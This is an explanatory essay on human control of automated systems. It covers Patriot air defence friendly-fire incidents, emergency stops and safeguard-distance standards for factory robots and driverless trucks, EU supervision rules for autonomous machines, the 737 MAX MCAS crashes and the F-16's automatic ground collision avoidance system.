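In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right time. Vane described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The resulting study was the Patriot Vigilance project, but its focus quickly shifted from operators' alertness to why an alert operator might still let the system fire.

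The Army trained Patriot crews in a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question" (Hawley, 2007). Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training did not include this information. Crews could therefore veto an engagement but did not know when they might need to. According to a leaked Army briefing reported by CBS-11 (2004), a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but this warning was not shared.

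The Army's own board criticised Patriot training for "rote drills", which prepare a crew to carry out an engagement smoothly but not to question one. After 1991 the Army had also reduced its crews' training and experience, and it often put inexperienced people in key posts. The board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

Hawley blames the operator's role itself as well as the training. Patriot's designers, like those of the process plants Bainbridge described, paid little attention to what work automation left for operators or whether people could do it. As engineers added automation over 25 years, the operator's job gradually changed from controlling engagements to supervising them, but the Army kept testing and training as though it had not. Testers who noticed the resulting problems tended to file them as training issues for someone to fix later, and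 most were never fixed.

Patriot operators formally had a veto. American policy had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but Hawley found that nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone sitting at the console. Hawley describes an automated system with a badly trained crew as "a de facto fully automated system".

This explanation predates the shootdowns. In 1992 Hawley drafted a paper warning the Army about automation in air defence, later published as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), and a warrant officer on the investigating team said that it had predicted everything that happened. The evidence on vetoes is thinner. *Patriot Wars* gives no count of how often crews correctly stopped an engagement, and a board has no wreckage to investigate when a veto succeeds. The two wrong shots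 in the 11 engagements by American units show that the veto failed in those cases, but not how often crews failed to use it.

### Whether there was time for more judgement

By contrast, *Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk much, because missile defence is so fast and Patriot's identification problems left crews very little time or information to overrule it. It blames the development process, in which the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, did not test whether operators could cope until it was too late to change the design.

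Hawley accepts much of this. *Patriot Wars* also criticises the development process and treats ballistic missile engagements as too complex and too short for a person to control each step. In a saturation attack, an operator who intervenes too much can cause the defence to fail.

The automatic mode also had successes in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage. Commanders feared chemical warheads, so crews tried to hit the missiles at high altitude, which left them even less time to act.

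But the Board also found that operating the system largely automatically was poorly suited to this war. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while the nine missiles arrived, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the computer misclassified one sortie in 10,000, an invented rate, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. In a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, nearly all of the same computer's alarms would be right. How far a crew should trust the computer therefore depends on the mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles in the air, but the Patriot crews had learned to trust it in all conditions.

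The Board recommended "more operator involvement and control", with changes to software, displays and training. Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not have been enough, because the computer classified the targets. Patriot shot down the F/A-18 with that restriction in place.

Other cases suggest that extra time does not help much if the operator has poor information. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *Machine Failing*, the decision to fire came four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The ship's system had the correct altitude, but the crew reported the climbing airliner as descending. Years earlier, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built the system, had pushed for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to work this out during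 combat by comparing readings taken at different times.

A Navy inquiry into the loss of another F/A-18, over the Red Sea in December 2024, found a similar failure to use a stop command. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, although someone had radioed, "Stop shooting at us."

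Lack of time is therefore a much stronger objection to asking crews to reason through each engagement as it happens than to doing that thinking beforehand. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles, a full set of IFF codes, a warning about false tracks and an unambiguous launch order would have taken none of the crews' time at the console. Holding fire against a doubtful track does take time, and whether that is acceptable depends on how likely the track is to be real, which commanders can estimate better before a shift than a crew can during it.

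### What changed afterwards

The Air Force first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by withdrawing Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before such permission can. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against one. In 2017 Hawley described similar restrictions as still in place.

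The Army then added a control called Weapon Safe. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, explains that the control requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It has the same effect as leaving the launchers on standby, without that workaround's drawbacks. Consent to a particular engagement is also much harder to give by accident than an order to ready the launchers. Against fast missiles, though, requiring consent brings back the delay that automatic mode was meant to remove.

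Other changes gave operators more information. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (December 2004) listed satellite radios linking battalions to higher headquarters, and software that was better at identifying and classifying aircraft and matching tracks. The Army also tried a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, reasoning that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. Hawley (2007) thought it promising, provided that it could improve decisions without making them too slow. New operator screens took longer. Defense News' *Raytheon’s new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less ‘Pong’* (2018) described Raytheon's redesign as the first in decades.

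Training improved less. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to query the computer's classification, but the Army did not make courses much longer, and it still reassigned people before they became experts. In the 2006 test of software meant to correct the problems, simulated friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent". After a later test, the Pentagon's head of operational testing concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. *Patriot Wars* reports that similar incidents continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

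Friendly fire has also occurred in the war with Iran in 2026. U.S. Central Command (2026) announced on 2 March that three American F-15s had been involved in a friendly fire incident in Kuwait and that the pilots were safe. *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (CBS News, 2026) described it as Kuwaiti fire. An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary finding that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The finding does not mention operators' displays or controls, and a full investigation is under way.

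## Factory robots and driverless machines

Air defence crews have to work within whatever time an attack leaves them, but factory engineers can usually measure how long a machine takes to stop and then decide how close people may come to it. They have unusually precise rules for stop controls, and they treat the stop button as a last resort.

### The emergency stop

An emergency stop includes the red button, the circuits that process its signal, and the switches, drives and brakes that act on that signal. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard ISO 13850, covers all of these parts. Under the standard, a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, and the stop overrides every other function of the machine.

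IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, distinguishes three stop categories.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Allowed for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once, and the machine coasts or its brakes catch it | Yes |
| 1 | It stays on while the machine slows down under control, then goes off | Yes |
| 2 | It stays on while the machine slows down, and afterwards | No |

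If a category 0 stop cuts the power at once, a heavy saw blade may spin freely for a long time. A category 1 stop can use the motor to brake the blade before the power is cut. Designers use a risk assessment to choose between the two. A category 2 stop is unsuitable for emergencies because it leaves the motor powered, so the motor can move again if its controller fails. Manufacturers' documents are not always consistent about which categories are suitable for emergency stops. ABB describes its emergency-stop software as usable for category 1 or 2 with additional equipment, while a SICK manual reposted by ManualsHive limits a robot's emergency stop to categories 0 and 1, as does ISO 13850.

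A Category 2 stop keeps the motors powered, so work can resume sooner. This makes it useful for a protective stop, which a safeguard triggers when someone comes too close. The SICK manual allows a protective stop to reset automatically, but an emergency stop always needs a manual reset.

That reset must not restart the machine. Under IEC 60204-1, as quoted by ABB, it may "only permit restarting", so somebody must then operate a start control. Suppose a worker presses the button on a packing line and reaches in to free a jammed carton. A colleague at the other end sees the idle line and twists the button to release it. If that restarted the line, it could crush the worker's arm. Instead, the colleague has to take a second step, which gives them another chance to look for people inside. ISO 13850 also requires the instructions to call for an inspection before anyone resets the button. The Patriot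 batteries of 2003 lacked this separation when their launchers were on standby.

A colleague can still reset a stop button and press start without checking whether anyone is inside the machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, therefore requires lockable isolating switches on machines where reconnecting the energy could endanger someone. A worker can lock the switch and keep the key while inside.

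The same regulation calls the emergency stop "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Unlike most of the other measures, an emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger and reaching the button in time.

### Using distance to gain time

A light curtain is a row of invisible beams across the opening to a dangerous area. When a person breaks a beam, it sends a stop signal without waiting for anyone to notice or decide. Engineers then have to work out how far from the danger to put it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of ISO 13855, covers this calculation. Drives and Controls gives its formula as:

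S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from detection until the dangerous movement stops. Controls, Drives & Automation explains that DDS allows for a hand or arm that reaches some distance over, through or under the beams. Z is any extra distance needed for the particular installation.

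Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1,600 millimetres per second, a common assumption in such calculations. The other figures here are invented. The arm stops half a second after detection, DDS is 150 millimetres and Z is 50:

(1,600 × 0.5) + 150 + 50 = 1,000 millimetres

If the brakes wear and the arm takes one second to stop, the required distance grows to 1.8 metres, and a light curtain one metre away is 0.8 metres too close. The curtain still detects people and the arm still stops, so a simple functional test would not reveal the problem, and someone has to measure the stopping time again to find it.

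Relying on the emergency stop would require a much greater distance. Even if a colleague is watching, taking two and a half seconds to notice the danger, decide and press the button would raise T from half a second to three seconds and the required distance to five metres.

The formula is the time budget rearranged, and the engineer sets the time to harm by choosing a distance. Where there is no room for that distance, the engineer can delay the person with a locked guard. If someone could reach the moving parts before they stop, the Machinery Regulation requires the guard to stay locked until the danger has passed.

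A driverless truck complicates the calculation because it may be moving towards the person. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that the new edition accounts for this movement after detection. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024) also lists a new calculation for mobile machines when a person's direction of approach is unknown.

In a simplified example, a truck travelling at two metres per second needs 0.2 seconds to detect a person and one second to brake. It covers 1.4 metres in that time, while the person walks 1.9 metres towards it. The truck therefore has to detect the person at least 3.3 metres away, before any allowances are added. At half the speed and with the same braking force, it needs only about 1.6 metres, because the truck covers less ground and the person has less time to approach.

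### Working next to a robot

A technician who has to stand beside a robot to teach it a new movement cannot rely on distance for safety. The Machinery Regulation normally allows a machine to run with a guard open only in a special mode. This mode disables all others, and the dangerous parts move only while the operator holds a control. The mode must also reduce the risk, for instance by making the robot move slowly. Each position of the mode selector must correspond to a single mode, and the technician can lock the selector in position, which protects against mode confusion.

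On a robot, the technician's hand-held control is usually a three-position enabling device, a switch on the teaching unit. The robot cannot move while the switch is released. A light squeeze to the middle position permits movement, and a hard squeeze stops the robot again.

A three-position switch stops the robot both when it is released and when it is squeezed hard, because a frightened person may either let go or clench their hand. A two-position switch would stop the robot if the technician let go, but a clenched hand would keep it running. After a hard squeeze, the technician has to release the switch completely before pressing it to the middle position again. Otherwise the robot could start moving as the hand relaxed.

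The enabling device makes stopping the default, so the robot also stops if the technician faints or drops the unit. The robot still keeps moving briefly after something frightens the technician. At 250 millimetres per second, the usual speed limit for this work, it can travel 125 millimetres in half a second, which is enough to trap a hand. The device also does not protect a second person in the cell who is not holding one, or a technician who has taped it into the middle position.

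The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers people and robots sharing a workspace more fully. It incorporates rules previously in a separate technical specification, states the requirements for individual safety functions more explicitly, and adds cybersecurity where it affects safety. It also treats collaboration as a property of the whole application rather than of the robot arm. This is sensible because an arm that moves gently enough to bump into someone safely when fitted with a soft gripper is still dangerous when it holds a knife.

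### What a remote supervisor can do

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) pointed out that the existing Machinery Directive assumed that machines had a driver or operator and set no requirements for autonomous ones. The new regulation covers autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse trucks, and requires them, where relevant, to have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information and alerts and give the machine limited orders.

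The regulation describes this surveillance as "non permanent", so the supervisor does not have to watch constantly, but the machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its area. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need intervention. These requirements are much more specific than the feedback clause in the American weapons directive. Under the regulation's general section on ergonomics, designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which fits Bainbridge's warning about vigilance.

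However, if a truck's sensors misidentify a crouching worker as a box, the truck will not send an alert, and a supervisor who relies on alerts will have no reason to look at the camera.

The supervisor can only order the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor cannot steer it around a pallet, for example, or switch off its obstacle detection to get it moving again. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices must be working.

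The regulation's recitals do not explain these limits, but its other provisions suggest a reason. An autonomous mobile machine must perform all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement, even while carrying out a remote order. A remote start therefore leaves the machine's obstacle detection working. An order to ignore an obstacle would transfer that job to someone who may have just looked up from another screen and who sees the scene through a delayed camera feed. The regulation also classes anyone who guides a machine by remote control as a driver, and remote-controlled machines have separate rules.

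This precaution can cause unnecessary delays. If a truck halts in front of a loose plastic sheet, it may have to stay there until someone walks over, even though the supervisor can see that the sheet is harmless.

The conditions also apply to the stop order, which is harder to justify. Read literally, they would block a remote stop when the camera fails or a protective device breaks, which is when a supervisor might most want to stop the machine. Under another provision, a broken protective device should already have stopped the machine, but a camera failure need not have. The sensible reading is that the conditions should restrict starting and moving but not stopping. Official guidance could settle the point, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the editors were still finalising the notes on autonomous mobile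 machines.

### The dates and the missing AI rules

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 directive, but some of its requirements for AI will come later. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including the human oversight duty in Article 14. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the change is meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

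Supporters and critics disagree about how well workers will be protected until the new rules are ready. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that workers will have weaker guarantees until then. During the transition, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard cannot create a protection missing from the law.

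They give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, so the driver has to brake by hand. Afterwards, nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault, because there is no record. The Machinery Regulation already partly solves this. Machines with self-evolving behaviour, which can change through learning, must be able to record data on their safety software's decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. But the record exists only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies. It would not give the driver or a safety representative a right to see what went wrong, so the complaint is partly justified even for machines the rule covers.

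### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting all power to a crane with an electromagnet would drop its load. The Machinery Regulation requires designers to prevent such falls, including during a power failure, and allows some circuits to stay powered to hold parts in place. A safe stop may therefore mean cutting power to the motors but not to the magnet. Similarly, if a machine's power-assisted steering loses power, the machine must remain steerable long enough to stop.

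Stopping a machine can also prolong an injury, since a robot arm that has pinned someone against a table will keep them there if its brakes lock. ISO 13850 therefore forbids an emergency stop from interfering with the release of trapped people, and the Machinery Regulation provides for safeguard movements where necessary, such as rollers opening to free a hand.

The regulation exempts machines from having an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, because it would neither shorten the stopping time nor allow the special measures that the danger requires. This exception is narrower than the one in Senator Kelly's weapons bill, because it depends on whether the control would help.

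A mobile machine may be safer if it moves elsewhere before stopping. A driverless truck that halts in a fire exit blocks people's escape, which is one reason to let a supervisor move it to a safe position. But moving during an emergency also has risks, and a driverless taxi has harmed someone while moving to reach its safe state.

### When a wireless stop loses its link

A wireless stop button is useless if its signal cannot reach the machine. The controller therefore usually sends a regular signal to confirm that the link works, and the machine stops if that signal disappears. The European Union requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically and immediately if they detect no validation signal "within a specified time".

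The regulation lets the designer choose how long a signal interruption can last before the machine starts to brake, but this delay takes up part of the time available for stopping. A machine travelling at two metres per second with a half-second limit covers a metre before it starts to brake. Cutting the limit to a tenth of a second reduces the distance to 20 centimetres, but any interruption longer than that will stop the machine. In a warehouse full of metal shelving, this could happen many times a day.

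Autonomous machines depend less on the link because they have their own safety functions. A truck with working obstacle detection can brake for a person without a signal from its supervisor. But it is still not allowed to operate without an active supervisory function, so a long loss of contact should stop it too, wherever it is.

When a portable control unit is switched off or out of range, its red button looks the same as when it works, so a worker may waste several seconds pressing it before looking for another. ISO (2015) has separate clauses on portable control stations and on resetting cableless ones. A button that lights up only while the link works would show the worker before an emergency whether the unit is connected.

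### False stops and bypassed safeguards

Unnecessary stops reduce production. If a truck's scanner stops it 20 times a shift for loose plastic, and a worker needs two minutes each time to walk over and restart it, the warehouse loses 40 minutes of the truck's work. Somebody will eventually be tempted to tape over the scanner. If they do, the emergency stop, meant as a backup, becomes the main safeguard.

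The Machinery Regulation requires protective devices that are "not easy to by-pass", and manufacturers must account for misuse they can reasonably foresee. A tamper-proof scanner would stop people from taping over it, but it would not prevent the 40 minutes of lost production and might lead them to look for another way round. Where possible, it is better to remove the reason for taping. A truck that slows down when it first detects something needs a shorter stopping distance, so it can pass objects that would have stopped it at full speed. The regulation also allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention if this creates no danger, so a truck could continue by itself once the plastic has blown away.

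A machine should not restart automatically after an emergency stop just because its sensors detect a clear path. The person who pressed the button may have seen something the sensors cannot detect.

Learning software could weaken a safeguard without anyone adjusting the scanner. A driverless truck that changed its detection after every false stop might gradually begin to ignore low, slow-moving objects, including people kneeling to pick something up. The Machinery Regulation forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to dangerous situations, whether an operator makes them or the machine does while learning.

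## Two flight control functions: the Boeing 737 MAX and the F-16

A factory robot can usually stop where it is, but pilots have to keep flying while they work out why an aircraft's controls are moving. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the F-16 fighter both have functions that can move the controls against the pilot's input. The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has saved 12 pilots, according to the laboratory that helped develop it.

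### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that the engines and their casings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing added MCAS to counter the upward push by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots move the same surface when they trim the aircraft so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

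The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both crash investigations because Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the United States. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps (panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing) were fully retracted, and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. A reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to meet the last condition.

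Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels, but this override was temporary. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they used the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A broken sensor can keep giving the same false reading indefinitely, so MCAS could undo the pilots' correction as often as they made it.

To disable MCAS permanently, pilots had to use two cutout switches on the control stand. These disconnected the stabilizer's motor from all electrical commands, including the pilots' own, so pilots had to trim by hand. Extending the flaps also kept MCAS from acting, but only until someone retracted them.

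### Three flights with a false sensor reading

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had landed it safely despite the same fault. On both flights the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one.

The earlier crew's control column began to shake at take-off, a warning of an approaching stall, and kept shaking for the whole flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds. They trimmed back, and the same thing happened several more times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost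 at once, and disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB does not list the stabilizer's movements among the reported problems, so the most useful thing the crew had learned may not have reached the next crew.

The crew of flight 610 faced the same shaking column and conflicting readings. They too trimmed back after the first movement, and again after the second. Then they extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, though the last few only in part. The flap lever had in effect switched MCAS off and on, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the crew knew this.

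Nine days after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text included a description, which the Lion Air crews had not had, of what a false angle-of-attack reading could cause, such as repeated nose-down trim. It also had an instruction for pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, four months after the change. Shortly after lift-off, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the reading from the right. The captain's column began to shake, the readings on the two sides disagreed, and the crew received a general caution alert. MCAS moved the stabilizer for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. Five seconds after that correction, MCAS moved the stabilizer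 again. The captain reversed all of the second movement but not the rest of the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches and then, according to the flight data, used them.

By that point the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The switches had stopped MCAS, but they had also disconnected the electric trim, which would have been the quickest way to undo its effects. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder captured two brief pilot trim commands that moved the stabilizer, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

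A switch that disabled only the automatic commands would have been more useful, because it would have left the pilots' electric trim working. A switch that cuts off both has an advantage when a wiring fault is driving the motor, because it works whatever the source of the command. With MCAS, though, the crew had to choose between leaving the motor on, which MCAS could use to counter their inputs, and losing electric trim.

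The crews also lacked feedback about the cause. Disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors caused the airspeed and altitude readings to disagree. The crews received alerts about the airspeed and altitude readings, but the NTSB lists no alert about the angle-of-attack sensors.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not, and assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and follow memorised procedures. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the controls. That phrase comes from FAA guidance on flight testing, according to which such forces would not last for "any significant duration". The passage gives no figure in seconds, but it leaves almost no time in the time budget for noticing and deciding.

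Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the test pilots' control column did not shake and they received no airspeed or altitude alerts. They had only one problem to identify, while the airline crews had several at once and no indication of which mattered most.

These results affected how carefully Boeing had to guard against the failure. Aviation engineers rate a hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a higher rating brings stricter requirements. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS action in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to respond in time. In 2016 it extended MCAS to lower speeds, repeated the assessment in a simulator and kept the rating. Expecting pilots to respond in time therefore reduced the protection required, which made the aircraft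 more dependent on them doing so.

The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect them. It noted a similarity to the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, where French investigators found that a succession of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes.

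In Boeing's defence, its assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and the company used them for all its models. The earlier Lion Air crew also showed that the cutout switches could save the aircraft. The NTSB report doesn't establish how well the crews flew, because it relied on preliminary findings from the two inquiries and, as the NTSB stressed when announcing the recommendations, did not analyse the pilots' actions.

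A design can be at fault even if better flying would have saved the aircraft. Boeing assumed in its analysis that pilots would recognise a "continuous" unwanted movement as a runaway stabilizer, for which they had a memorised procedure. MCAS stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches, then started again five seconds later, so pilots probably saw it less as a runaway than as something they could handle with those switches. Even the crew that survived used the cutout switches only after several of these cycles.

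The NTSB asked the FAA to require that manufacturers, when they assume pilots will respond promptly to a failure, consider every alert that might accompany it. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, because a joint study by the FAA and industry had found the existing methods unsatisfactory in 2002. It recommended systems that show pilots which action to take first. Another alert might have made matters worse if it had not directed pilots to the cutout switches, although designers often respond to a missed problem by adding one.

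### The software update and the warnings that pilots could not silence

By September 2019 Boeing had developed an MCAS update to provide what the NTSB called "additional layers of protection". The flight data show that comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault on all three flights, because their readings always differed by at least about 20 degrees. If MCAS had been limited to one movement, it would have stopped trimming against the pilots after ten seconds. A cap on its total movement could have ensured that pilots could always hold the nose up with the column.

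A computer that compares two sensors can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. It can safely keep MCAS inactive when they disagree, but the stall warning may still respond to the false reading. Ice could also freeze both sensors at similar angles, so that they agree but are both wrong. In August 2026 the FAA proposed a fix for the 737's sensors after frozen vanes caused false stall warnings on another type of airliner, the MD-90 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors*).

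American law now also requires the 737 MAX to have a synthetic angle-of-attack system, which calculates the angle from other measurements to check the sensors, and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. The law permits equivalents to both. The deadline for existing aircraft depends on when the FAA certifies the 737 MAX 10, the largest version, according to the agency's implementation plan (FAA, 2025).

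It did so on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that new 737s must have the changes from October 2027 and existing MAX aircraft from October 2029. The MAX 10 is the first airliner the FAA has certified under the full requirements of a 2020 law that calls for more thorough safety assessments and studies of how crews respond.

A way to silence the stall warning would have helped the Lion Air crew that flew to its destination with the column shaking throughout. A constant false warning makes a second problem harder to notice, and it can hide a real stall because the column is already shaking. But pilots can now also silence a real warning that they believe is false, and in a stall they may have only seconds to discover the mistake. The synthetic measurement reduces that risk by giving pilots evidence to judge the warning by, so it makes sense for the law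 to require both changes together.

The timetable is harder to defend, because some passengers could still be flying in aircraft without these changes 11 years after the Lion Air crash. Retrofitting a large fleet takes time, and the MCAS update deals with the most dangerous consequence of a false reading, but the update leaves pilots with warnings they cannot turn off.

Regulators still rely on pilots to handle some faults. In October 2026 the FAA decided that a fault in the MAX 10's automated navigation, which can occur when a crew abandons certain landings, was not a safety concern. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency said pilots remain in control when the fault occurs. That can be a good reason, provided pilots notice the fault quickly amid the other demands of an abandoned landing.

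### How Auto GCAS predicts a collision

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilots' deaths to such accidents.

The US Air Force tried warnings first. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain why the warnings failed. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when the pilot already intends to pull up, and pilots learn to ignore it. Overloaded or disoriented pilots missed other warnings, and unconscious pilots could not respond. Extra training did not prevent the accidents, and neither total nor recent flying experience affected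 the accident rate.

Auto GCAS takes over the controls instead. It works in four steps.

1. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery now, by rolling its wings level and pulling up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
2. It uses satellite positioning to place the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. It scans a fan-shaped area ahead, which bends into a turn, or an eight-sided area if the aircraft is diving steeply.
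3. It divides that area into strips across the flight path and takes the highest point in each, which reduces the map to a side view of the ground ahead.
4. It lays the recovery path over that side view. If the two touch anywhere, the flight controls carry out the recovery.

In the first step, Auto GCAS calculates whether the aircraft can still avoid the ground, and it does not intervene while an escape is possible. A simpler system would predict the aircraft's path and act if the ground was in the way, but this would interrupt fighter pilots, who often point their aircraft at the ground on purpose.

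### Why it waits until the last moment

The height an aircraft loses in such a recovery is roughly:

height lost = v × sin γ × t + (v² ÷ a) × (1 − cos γ)

v is the aircraft's speed, γ is the angle of its dive, t is the time it takes to roll level, and a is the upward acceleration after subtracting gravity. The first term is the height lost during the roll, and the second is the height lost during the pull-up.

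Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, and needs one second to roll level. After subtracting gravity, a 5 g pull-up gives about 4 g, or 39 metres per second squared, of upward acceleration. The aircraft loses 125 metres of height in the roll and about 215 in the pull-up, or about 340 metres in total. Auto GCAS doesn't need to intervene until the aircraft is a little above that height.

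A warning that allows three seconds to notice, decide and act has to sound 375 metres higher, at about 715 metres. If the pilot is practising an attack and plans to pull up at 500 metres, the warning will be a false alarm on every run. Auto GCAS will do nothing, because the pilot pulls up before it needs to act. If the pilot passes out at 600 metres, the warning is useless, but Auto GCAS still recovers the aircraft.

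Waiting therefore avoids nearly all conflict with a pilot who is flying normally. It also means the system doesn't have to allow time for a human to react in cases where a human can no longer help. Griffin and colleagues describe an automatic system as able to act after the pilot can no longer avoid the collision and then quickly return control.

This leaves little room for error. A late position reading or a slow roll uses up height the aircraft can't spare, so the design needs some margin. But each extra metre of margin makes the system more likely to interfere with a pilot who has the situation under control.

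The F-35 has a slightly different version, which prompts the pilot first and takes control only if the pilot does not respond, according to Host in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*. The prompt can come late enough to avoid most false alarms because the aircraft's survival doesn't depend on it.

### When the rules conflict

Three rules govern the F-16 system, in order of importance:

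1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not stop pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions is the purpose of Auto GCAS but its lowest priority. The system becomes inactive if preventing a collision might endanger the aircraft or obstruct the mission. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* gives the same priorities, ranking avoiding a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft.

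This order follows from what happens when the system is wrong. If Auto GCAS fails to act when it should, the pilot is no worse off than in an F-16 without it, but an activation at the wrong time could cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. An upside-down aircraft flies towards the ground when it pulls "up", so a recovery based on a wrong orientation reading could be fatal. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* gives the example of a system that inhibits itself when it cannot verify the aircraft's orientation.

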